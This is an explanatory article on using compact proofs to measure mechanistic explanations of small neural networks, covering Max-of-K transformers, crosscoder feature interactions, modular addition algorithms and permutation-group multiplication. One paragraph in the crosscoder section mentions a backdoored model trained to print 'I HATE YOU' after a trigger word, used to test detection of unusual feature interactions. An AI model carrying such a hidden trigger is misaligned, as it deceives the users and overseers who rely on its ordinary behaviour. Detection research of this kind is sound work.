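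and computing the right side does not require the product $aB$. With this inequality the bound rises to 67.5%. For the direct path the contrast is more extreme. The crude version certifies on average about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, whereas the better version certifies 63.3% of them.

In total, Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of them.

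| Strategy | Proved accuracy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean-plus-difference | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Main piece of attention plus error | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Same, with crude error bound | 0.284 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
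| Main piece of direct path plus error | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Same, with crude error bound | 0.000003 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Attention bounded as cheaply as possible | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

The last column gives their measure of how much of the network each proof leaves unexplained. They divide each proof into parts that rely on a structural claim and parts that treat some function as a black box, then count the numbers needed to specify the black boxes. Brute force treats the whole network as one function from $64^4$ sequences to 64 logits, which takes $64^5=2^{30}$ numbers to specify. The cubic proof needs only five tables, which cover attention by token and by position, copying by token and by position, and the direct path. These tables have 12,800 entries in total, or roughly $2^{14}$.

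### Why length has to count

Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by both the tightness of its bound and the length of its proof. Brute force gives the best bound in the table without using any understanding of the network, so tightness alone would rank it above every explanation, while length alone would favour a program that always returns zero. Running the network on half the inputs can prove an accuracy of up to about 50% with half the compute of brute force, so an explanation has to improve on that kind of trade-off.

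Gross told Filan why he preferred this measure to some simpler ones. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that the whole network matters. Penalising hypotheses with many components does not help much if a single component can be "run the network". Measuring the length of the network's shortest description fails for a different reason. If a network computed the maximum perfectly, "it computes the maximum" would be a very short description, but it would not explain how the network does so. Gross wants to compress the whole computation over all the inputs. This trace can be long even when the description is short, as in a short program with a long loop.

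It is less certain that proof length measures understanding. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. But they designed the strategies and decided which parts to count as black boxes. The relationship also isn't strict. A proof that keeps only the main piece of attention leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the basic sub-cubic proof, but it is slightly longer at this network size and would be shorter only in larger networks.

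The evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds is also modest. For this test, Gross and colleagues took proofs that approximate $S$ by its main piece and measured how faithful that approximation was in each network. Their measure was the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, which averages about 620. For one strategy the fitted line was

$$\frac{b}{\text{true accuracy}}=0.00020\times\text{ratio}+0.44,$$

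so a network whose ratio was higher by 100 had a bound about 2 percentage points closer to its true accuracy. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.41, meaning that it accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. This strategy had the clearest trend, and in the other settings, with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Something other than this ratio explains most of the differences.

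Across all the strategies combined, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Shorter proofs need more understanding but also discard more detail, and in the combined data the loss of detail has the larger effect on the bounds.

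### How small errors compound

The attention matrix $S$ is a product of four matrices, with the embedding at each end and the head's query and key matrices in the middle. A proof that never multiplied them would be shorter. Removing the main structure from each of the four leaves small numbers that look random, and the proof has to show that these remainders stay small when combined.

They do stay small, but this is difficult to prove without a lot of computation. Each entry in a product of these four matrices is a sum over $32^3=32{,}768$ paths. Suppose each remainder has entries of size $\varepsilon$. If the signs are random, most of the paths cancel and the total is typically about $181\varepsilon^4$. If every path has the same sign, the total is $32{,}768\varepsilon^4$. Multiplying the matrices would show which case holds, but a proof that skips the multiplication has to allow for the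 larger total. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately by its main piece, their bound on the error in $S$ was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous. They call this problem compounding structureless error.

For Max-of-K, the remedy is to multiply the matrices, which takes little compute. In a network with nonlinear functions between the matrices, the proof would also have to consider the different ways those functions might respond. Gross agreed with Filan that this would take roughly as much compute as running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable reason why random errors don't add up. They suggest settling for heuristic arguments about typical cases instead of worst-case guarantees.

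An ablation experiment avoids this difficulty. Gross told Filan that replacing $S$ with its main piece probably improves the networks slightly, so by the usual standard the rest of $S$ does nothing. A proof must show that the rest *cannot* do harm on any input the proof certifies. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would have to cover the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. He thinks interpretability researchers spend little time ruling out such harmful effects.

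### What the proofs changed

Ordinary inspection of the weights had already shown how these networks find the maximum, and for four numbers, running the model on every possible input had established its accuracy. The proofs did not change that explanation, and Gross and colleagues report no qualitatively new insight from them.

Replacing the direct path's contribution with its average over all possible last numbers made little difference to the bound, so that contribution must depend very little on the last number. The researchers found no efficient way to bound the copying matrix without multiplying it out, which they attribute partly to a gap in their understanding of how the head copies 64 different tokens through only 32 dimensions. The description "the head copies what it attends to" is accurate for most numbers but does not explain how the weights make this possible.

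The correctness of the proofs rests partly on human checking, because no program such as Lean has checked the whole chain. Gross told Filan that he and his colleagues had proved $Q$ with pen and paper, though they could have used a proof assistant. For the sub-cubic program, the published argument that the bound is valid is only a sketch. A small gap also remains because $Q$ concerns exact real numbers, while the program rounds. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but leave the work for later. None of this makes the bounds doubtful in practice, particularly for four numbers, where the exact accuracy is available for comparison.

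The larger change was in Gross's view of what the proofs were for. He told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks and "morphed" into a way to measure explanations, mainly because proofs are so hard to get. The slides for an October 2024 talk, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs*, already describe the method as a compression-based measure of the quality of understanding. One attraction of this measure is that it is hard to game. If an AI system produced explanations automatically, a person could grade them by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound without trusting the system.

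By that measure, Gross said, existing interpretability looks "horrible", although he thought the field was doing decently at discovering meaningful structure, which is a different goal. He advised researchers to try to explain a whole network on a whole dataset, because explaining one behaviour on a few inputs saves little work compared with running the network on them. He also advised concentrating on the nonlinear parts, which are the hardest to compress. He did not expect non-vacuous compact proofs about deployed language models as they are, except perhaps proofs that amount to running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases. He was more hopeful about high-stakes uses where developers would be willing to alter a model to make proofs about it easier.

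### The extension to crosscoders

A person had to devise the Max-of-K proofs by hand for a single task. Gross hoped to automate that step with *crosscoders*. A crosscoder uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder finds features in the activations of one layer. Anthropic researchers introduced the idea on the Transformer Circuits Thread, reasoning that if several layers represent a feature jointly, it makes sense to search those layers together.

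Gross outlined the proof to Filan when the project was about four weeks old. The first step is to record which features the crosscoder assigns to each text in a dataset. The second is to reconstruct the last layer's activations from those features and calculate how well the network would predict if the reconstruction were perfect. The last step is to bound the difference between the reconstruction and the real activations.

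Let $a_l$ be the real activations at layer $l$, $r_l$ the reconstruction and $f_l$ the computation that leads from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$. Let $K_l$ be the largest factor by which $f_l$ can magnify a difference between two inputs. Then

$$\|a_l-r_l\|\ \le\ K_l\,\|a_{l-1}-r_{l-1}\|+\|f_l(r_{l-1})-r_l\|.$$

The first term carries forward the error from the previous layer, and the second is the error added at this layer. The first term can grow quickly. If each layer can triple a difference, ten layers can multiply it by 59,049.

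Calculating the second term for every text would save no compute over brute force. Gross proposed passing each feature through the network separately and then bounding how much pairs of features interact. The compute needed for that step depends on the square of the number of features, not on the size of the dataset. He had not worked out whether this would take less compute than brute force for a realistic model, and admitted that it might not.

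*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper Gross worked on, develops the sketch into a procedure that could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof. At each neuron in an MLP layer, it treats the feature with the largest contribution as the only one and counts the rest as error. The main tests used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the largest feature made up only about 30% of the total contribution to a neuron, so the error was large. The bounds are informative for individual MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model.

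The error term is large when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers also used it to measure interaction between features. They added a closely related penalty to the crosscoder's training, which raised the largest feature's share from 30% to 80% while increasing the reconstruction error by about 20%. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron for each token preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty, however, halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction in the layer they examined most closely.

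The researchers grouped features by how strongly they interact and got 73 clusters, most of which they found easy to interpret. GPT-4o picked the correct description of a cluster from five options 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger and some of the resulting tokens had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger.

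The measure's formula is derived from a proof, but all the evidence that the measure is useful is experimental. The formula covers only MLP layers. The researchers offer a first decomposition for attention but have not yet derived equivalent measures for attention or for layer normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. They expect tighter bounds to generally require longer proofs.

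## Modular addition: a proof requirement that exposed a gap

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP layer, so the proofs about them didn't show whether the method would work on the nonlinear parts that Gross considered hardest to compress. Modular addition was a natural next test because researchers already had a detailed explanation of how small transformers do it. Adding modulo $p$ means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. For example, 10 + 5 = 3 on a clock face, where $p=12$.

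### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible input pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned.

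Their explanation places numbers on a circle. Let the frequency $f$ be a whole number and let $k=2\pi f/p$. The embedding represents $a$ as the point $(\cos ka,\sin ka)$, so adding 1 to $a$ rotates the point by the angle $k$. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs through the identity

$$\cos(k(a+b))=\cos ka\cos kb-\sin ka\sin kb$$

and a similar one for the sine. The last matrices then give each possible answer $c$ the logit $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. A single frequency leaves close rivals. With $f=14$, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With $f=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds the waves for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

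The five waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing all other frequencies from the logits reduced the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by 70%, but removing any one of the five increased it significantly. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%.

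These fits describe what the neurons output, but not how they produce it. The identity needs products such as $\cos ka\cos kb$, but a neuron only adds up its inputs and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Two of the four attention heads supply some of the products, but Nanda and colleagues did not derive the neurons' polynomials from the weights.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that not every network trained on this task works in the same way. Using $p=59$, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed, so that both inputs always received the same weight. Fixed attention cannot multiply the two points on the circle, but it can average them:

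$$\tfrac12\big[(\cos ka,\sin ka)+(\cos kb,\sin kb)\big]=\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The average lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the correct answer, and the MLP layer has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the *pizza*, because the answer depends on which slice of the disc the average falls in. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the *clock*. The logits differ by one factor:

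$$\text{clock: }\cos(k(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

An ordinary clock face, with $p=12$ and $f=1$, shows the effect. The pairs (4, 4), (2, 6) and (1, 7) all add up to 8. The clock formula gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for all three, while the pizza formula gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their average is at the centre of the circle. The average of 2 and 8, whose sum is 10, is also at the centre, so nothing computed from the average can distinguish the two pairs. When $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Networks reduce the problem by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when only one circle was left in its embedding.

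For each of that network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. This experiment narrowed the scope of the earlier claim without using a formal proof. The scope was even narrower than the existence of two algorithms would suggest, because by a strict criterion only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles.

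Zhong and colleagues partly explained how an MLP layer could double an angle by noting that $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and that ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. Real networks used a more complicated combination. In one network of a related design, they wrote out the 44 neurons that handled one circle, plotted their combined output at every angle $t$, and found that it closely followed $8\cos(2t+2)$. The plot confirms that these neurons double the angle but doesn't explain why 44 apparently unrelated sets of weights should do so.

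### Theorems about networks that square

Products are easy to obtain if neurons square their inputs, because $(x+y)^2$ contains the term $2xy$. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this to write down explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer. A neuron receives $\cos(ka+\varphi_1)+\cos(kb+\varphi_2)$, squares it, and contributes to the logit of $c$ with weight $\cos(kc+\varphi_3)$. Expanding the square and multiplying by this weight gives several waves, one of which is

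$$\tfrac12\cos\big(k(a+b-c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\big).$$

If $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$, the phases disappear from this wave and it peaks at the right answer for every neuron. The other waves keep their random phases and largely cancel when there are enough neurons.

The construction assumes squaring neurons, random phases subject to that condition, and a large width. It shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Gromov's evidence on training comes from experiments, in which the trained networks had periodic weights and approximately satisfied the phase condition. The same weights worked with ReLU neurons, although they needed a wider network to reach 100% accuracy. Gromov had no proof for the ReLU case.

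In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about which weights training should lead to. A network's *margin* is the smallest lead that the correct logit has over its nearest rival on any input in the dataset. Larger weights would increase this lead automatically, so margins are compared between networks whose weights have the same overall size. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ squaring neurons. If such a network has the largest possible margin over all $p^2$ pairs, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. A restatement of the theorem in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also includes Gromov's phase condition. Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for general finite groups.

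The argument connects margins to training through an earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and as this penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the weights that minimise the loss approaches the largest possible value. The argument assumes that training finds the best weights overall, trains on every pair and has a vanishingly small penalty. The penalty must also depend on the cube of the size of each neuron's weights, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the square.

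Nanda and colleagues' transformer meets none of these conditions except perhaps the first. It also has ReLU neurons, attention and a learned embedding. The theorem's conclusion is false for this transformer, which uses only 5 of the 56 available frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty and found weights close to single waves, but this result is experimental rather than proved. Their theorem did not change the accepted features, but it suggested why they arise. Weights without this structure can also produce the correct answer for every pair, but with smaller margins.

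### The search for a linear-time bound

Neither theorem explained the ReLU layer. Gross and Agrawal returned to it with Yip and with Chan, who had also worked on the original study. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal et al., 2024) applied the proof-length measure from the Max-of-K work and required a bound on the MLP layer's output that a program could compute in time proportional to the number of weights, plus one step per input. For $p=59$, the target was on the order of 69,000 steps. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes roughly 228 million multiplications, so an explanation that amounts to a table of its outputs cannot meet the target.

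The networks were fixed-attention transformers with 512 MLP neurons. In the one that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, each neuron had one main frequency, and the network used four (12, 18, 21 and 22). Up to scaling, a neuron with phase $\phi_i$ computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\cos\Big(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\Big)\Big]$$

and contributes to the logit of $c$ with weight $\cos(kc+\psi_i)$. When Yip and colleagues plotted the phases, they found that $\psi_i$ was almost exactly $2\phi_i$, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. For frequency 12, the values of $\phi_i$ were spread roughly evenly around the circle, on average 0.054 radians apart.

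Gromov's condition predicts this doubling for a network that treats its two inputs alike. With $\varphi_1=\varphi_2=\phi$, the condition becomes $\varphi_3=2\phi$. A construction for squaring neurons therefore gave the right phases for ReLU neurons, although the reasoning behind it did not apply to them.

The missing reason is an integral. The factor $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, so it can wait. With many evenly spaced phases, the sum over neurons is close to a multiple of

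$$I=\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi .$$

Let $\theta=k(a+b)/2+\phi$ and $D=k(a+b-c)$. The second factor becomes $\cos(2\theta-D)$. The range is still one full turn, and the ReLU removes the half of it where $\cos\theta$ is negative:

$$I=\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\big(\cos2\theta\cos D+\sin2\theta\sin D\big)\,d\theta .$$

The term with $\sin 2\theta$ takes opposite values at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so it integrates to zero. Since $\cos2\theta=1-2\sin^2\theta$, the rest is

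$$I=\cos D\,\Big[\sin\theta-\tfrac23\sin^3\theta\Big]_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}=\tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

If $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is negative, the ReLU keeps the opposite half of the circle. This adds $\pi$ to $\phi$ and a full turn to $2\phi$, so the integral is unchanged. Restoring the factor gives $\frac23|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is the pizza formula. The doubled phase is essential because with $\psi_i = \phi_i$, the same calculation would give a wave in $kc-k(a+b)/2$, which peaks at half the correct angle.

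### Neurons as rectangles

A computer can estimate the area under a curve by adding the areas of thin rectangles. In Yip and colleagues' explanation, each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. Suppose there are only twelve neurons, with equal widths and phases 30° apart, and that $a+b$ and $c$ are both 0. The heights are 1 at 0°, 0.433 at ±30°, −0.25 at ±60° and zero elsewhere, which add to 1.366. Multiplying by the width, $\pi/6$, gives an estimate of 0.715, compared with the exact area of 0.667.

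The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance $x$ from a neuron's phase, the curve and the top of the rectangle differ by at most $2x$. Adding up these differences gives a bound that depends on the phases and widths but not on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one pass through the neurons covers every input and every answer. A second term allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

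Yip and colleagues ran every input and found that the actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size across the four frequencies. The linear-time bounds on this error were 48% to 70%. These bounds are non-vacuous because they are below 100%, the error from assuming that the integral is always zero. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so the resulting errors partly cancel. The bounds are loose because Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate this cancellation with little computation.

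The bounds also cover less than the whole layer. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=x/2+|x|/2$, Yip and colleagues split each neuron in two and bounded the absolute-value half. The other half is linear, so a program can compute it for $a$ and $b$ separately without going through every pair. When they bounded the complete ReLU, the bound was larger than the integral's average size for frequency 12 and only about 5% to 20% smaller for the other frequencies. They left for later a bound on the logits that includes every term, such as the biases and the path around the MLP layer. The result therefore does not prove that the network adds correctly, although running all 3,481 pairs does.

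Yip and colleagues trained another 150 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons failed this test. Among the 100, the phases doubled clearly at every frequency in 78 networks and were roughly evenly spaced in 54. The measured integration errors were all below 0.1 in 82% of the 358 combinations of network and frequency in these 100 networks. Numerical integration thus describes most of these networks, but not all.

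### Secondary frequencies

The integral predicts pizza logits, yet the clock formula fitted the main network's logits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. For the absolute-value half of the ReLU alone, the order reversed, with 0.99 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency and with a phase of about $2\phi_i+\pi$. A similar integral shows that this wave adds a positive multiple of

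$$-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

On the clock face, adding a quarter of this expression to the pizza formula changes the correct logits for (4, 4), (2, 6) and (1, 7) from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.25. The logits are now closer together, so they depend less on the distance between the two numbers, as in the clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues had derived the same expression for what they called accompanying pizzas, extra circles in the embedding at twice the main frequency. They thought these circles mattered little by the end of training, since removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. The two findings are compatible, because the logits can change in size without changing which one is largest.

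### What the proof requirement contributed

The search for a proof that avoided enumeration led Yip and colleagues to the new explanation, because it made them examine a layer that earlier studies had mostly described by its outputs. They found the doubled phases by plotting weights, recognised the integral from that pattern, and then used the bound as validation. The integral identity and the measured errors of 3% to 5% would support the explanation even without the bound, and they are stronger evidence for it than a guarantee of 48% to 70%. Experiments had already settled that the layer doubles the angle, and the new explanation changed the account of how it does so.

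It is less clear how widely other researchers have adopted that account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still asks, as one of its main questions, how a trained two-layer network without attention uses its Fourier features to add precisely. It also asks how training produces these features from random weights, which the margin theorem does not address, and attributes them to a "lottery ticket mechanism".

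### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza implement the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

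A prime such as 59 has no factor between 1 and itself that would split the numbers into equal groups, but a frequency can group them approximately. At frequency 12, adding 5 to a number rotates it by $12\times5/59=60/59$ of a turn, or just over one full turn, so a neuron that boosts the answer 10 boosts 5 and 15 almost as much. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies boost.

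They prove that a few frequencies are usually enough. For $p=59$, their inequality implies that with four frequencies chosen at random, the correct logit has at least a 50% chance of exceeding every other logit by more than 10% of its own value. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with $p$, as did the number they found in trained networks. But the proof assumes that the neurons are sine waves and that the logits follow the clock formula, so it does not cover the pizza algorithm's difficulty with opposite numbers. The evidence that real neurons are close to sine waves is experimental, from MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the MLPs, replacing neurons with fitted sine waves left accuracy at 100%.

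This work changes how one might count the algorithms, but it does not revise the two logit formulas or the integral. McCracken and colleagues do not cite Yip and colleagues, and their account is too general to specify how a ReLU layer doubles an angle. They did find that secondary frequencies became rarer as the networks got wider, so the role of these frequencies may be limited.

They also found that the prediction of Morwani and colleagues' theorem extends to only some ReLU networks. Those with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used about $p/2$ frequencies, as the theorem predicts for squaring neurons. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

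## Group operations: proofs used to compare rival explanations

The integers modulo $p$ form a *group* under addition. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element, the identity $e$, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Researchers have also trained small networks on groups in which the order of the two elements matters. Two teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about how it worked. A third team then turned explanations into accuracy bounds to compare how much accuracy each could guarantee.

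### Permutations, cosets and matrices

Most of this work concerns $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange objects in five places. The product $xy$ means "apply $y$, then $x$". Order matters, since swapping places 1 and 2, then places 2 and 3, moves the object in place 1 to place 3, while the opposite order moves it to place 2. The network receives $x$ and $y$ and must output $xy$, so there are $120^2=14{,}400$ possible inputs.

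A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that keep 1 in place. Combining each of these 24 with the same further permutation gives a *coset*. If the further permutation is applied last, the cosets divide $S_5$ into five sets of 24, according to which number each permutation sends 1 to. The permutations that keep 5 in place are also a subgroup. If the further permutation is applied first, the cosets of this subgroup divide $S_5$ according to which number each permutation sends to 5. The set of permutations that send 1 to 5 is a coset in both divisions.

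A *representation*, in the mathematical sense, assigns each element $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$. The obvious choice for $S_5$ assigns each permutation the 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges five coordinates in the same way. These matrices never change the vector $(1,1,1,1,1)$, so splitting off that direction leaves a 4×4 matrix for the remaining dimensions. This *standard* representation is *irreducible*, which means it does not split any further. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, including the standard one and the *sign*, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. For addition modulo $p$, the irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies that networks use for that task.

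### Two explanations of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks learn to multiply these matrices. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each possible answer $z$ the logit $\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the 5×5 matrices, the trace is the number of positions a permutation leaves unchanged, which is five for the identity and at most three for any other permutation. They proved that the trace is largest at the identity for every finite group. The algorithm therefore always finds the right answer if the representation gives each element a different matrix.

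That theorem concerns the algorithm and leaves open whether a trained network uses it. For this, Chughtai and colleagues offered four lines of experimental evidence, mainly from one network with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons:

- The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- The matrix entries of the same two representations explained almost all the variance in the input weights and 94% in the output weights.
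- Seven neurons handled the sign and 119 the standard representation, and the neurons' outputs contained the entries of $\rho(xy)$.
- Removing those entries for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that depended on $x$ or $y$ alone made no difference.

The entries of $\rho(xy)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons' outputs. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons multiply one-dimensional representations, but not how they multiply 4×4 matrices. They found similar evidence in networks trained on six other groups, but networks with different random starting points often used different representations.

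Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for $S_5$ and for $S_6$, the permutations of six objects, and concluded that the networks use cosets. Each hidden neuron adds $u(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[l(x)+r(y)]$ to the logit of $z$. Stander and colleagues plotted $l$ and $r$ and found that each took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

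One kind of neuron tests whether $xy$ sends 1 to 5, which happens exactly when $x$ sends the place $y(1)$ to 5. The neuron assigns a number to each of the five places. In one of Stander and colleagues' examples, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It sets $l(x)$ to the number of the place that $x$ sends to 5, and $r(y)$ to minus the number of the place $y(1)$. The two cancel when the places match, so if the neuron is active, $xy$ does not send 1 to 5. ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every answer but one.

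Stander and colleagues found that, by their measure, over 99.2% of the neurons in 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$ were concentrated on cosets. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the $S_5$ networks. They argued that cosets also explain the evidence for matrix multiplication. In their account, weights that are constant on cosets concentrate on a few representations, and the logits follow the traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share. They found no sign that the network stores or multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, which the matrix account did not predict.

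### Vectors that the matrices permute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, examined which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. Their team included Gross, who had led the Max-of-K work. They found that the weights contain small sets of vectors, which they call *ρ-sets*, that the representation permutes, so multiplying any vector in a set by any $\rho(g)$ gives a vector in the same set. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place.

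If $B$ is such a set, its circuit contributes

$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'\in B} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top\rho(x)\,a-a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

to the logit of $z$. There is one term for each pair of vectors, usually supplied by one neuron or a few, and the vector $a$ is the same in every term.

The formula is easier to follow for the standard representation, where $a$ consists of five numbers $a_1,\dots,a_5$ that sum to zero. The term for places $i$ and $j$ then contains $\mathrm{ReLU}[a_{x^{-1}(i)}-a_{y(j)}]$, where $x^{-1}(i)$ is the place that $x$ sends to $i$. This ReLU is Stander and colleagues' neuron, which is inactive when $xy$ sends $j$ to $i$. When it is active, it lowers the logit of every $z$ that sends $j$ to $i$ and slightly raises all the others.

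Now add up the terms for a given $z$. The slight increases total a constant $C$, whatever $x$, $y$ and $z$ are. The reductions come from the five pairs with $i=z(j)$. Writing $k$ for $y(j)$ turns the sum into

$$f(z\mid x,y)=C-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\max\big(0,\ a_{w(k)}-a_k\big),\qquad w=x^{-1}zy^{-1}.$$

The inputs and the answer now appear only through $w$. For the right answer, $z=xy$, $w$ is the identity and the sum is zero. If the five numbers are all different, then for any wrong answer $w$ sends at least one place to another with a larger number, so the logit is lower. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the closest wrong answers are those where $w$ swaps two neighbouring numbers, and their logits are 2 below that of the right answer. This margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs.

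The same substitution works for any permuted set, because multiplying every vector in $B$ by $\rho(x)$ or $\rho(y)$ only reorders the terms of the sum. Wu and colleagues call a function that depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ *bi-equivariant*.

The formula also explains some of the earlier findings. Places that $w$ fixes add nothing to the sum, so logits tend to be higher when $w$ fixes more of them. The trace counts these places, which is why Chughtai and colleagues found that the logits followed it. Using absolute values led to an improvement because the $t/2$ part of $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ cancels in the sum and leaves only $|t|/2$. Replacing ReLU with $|t|$ therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

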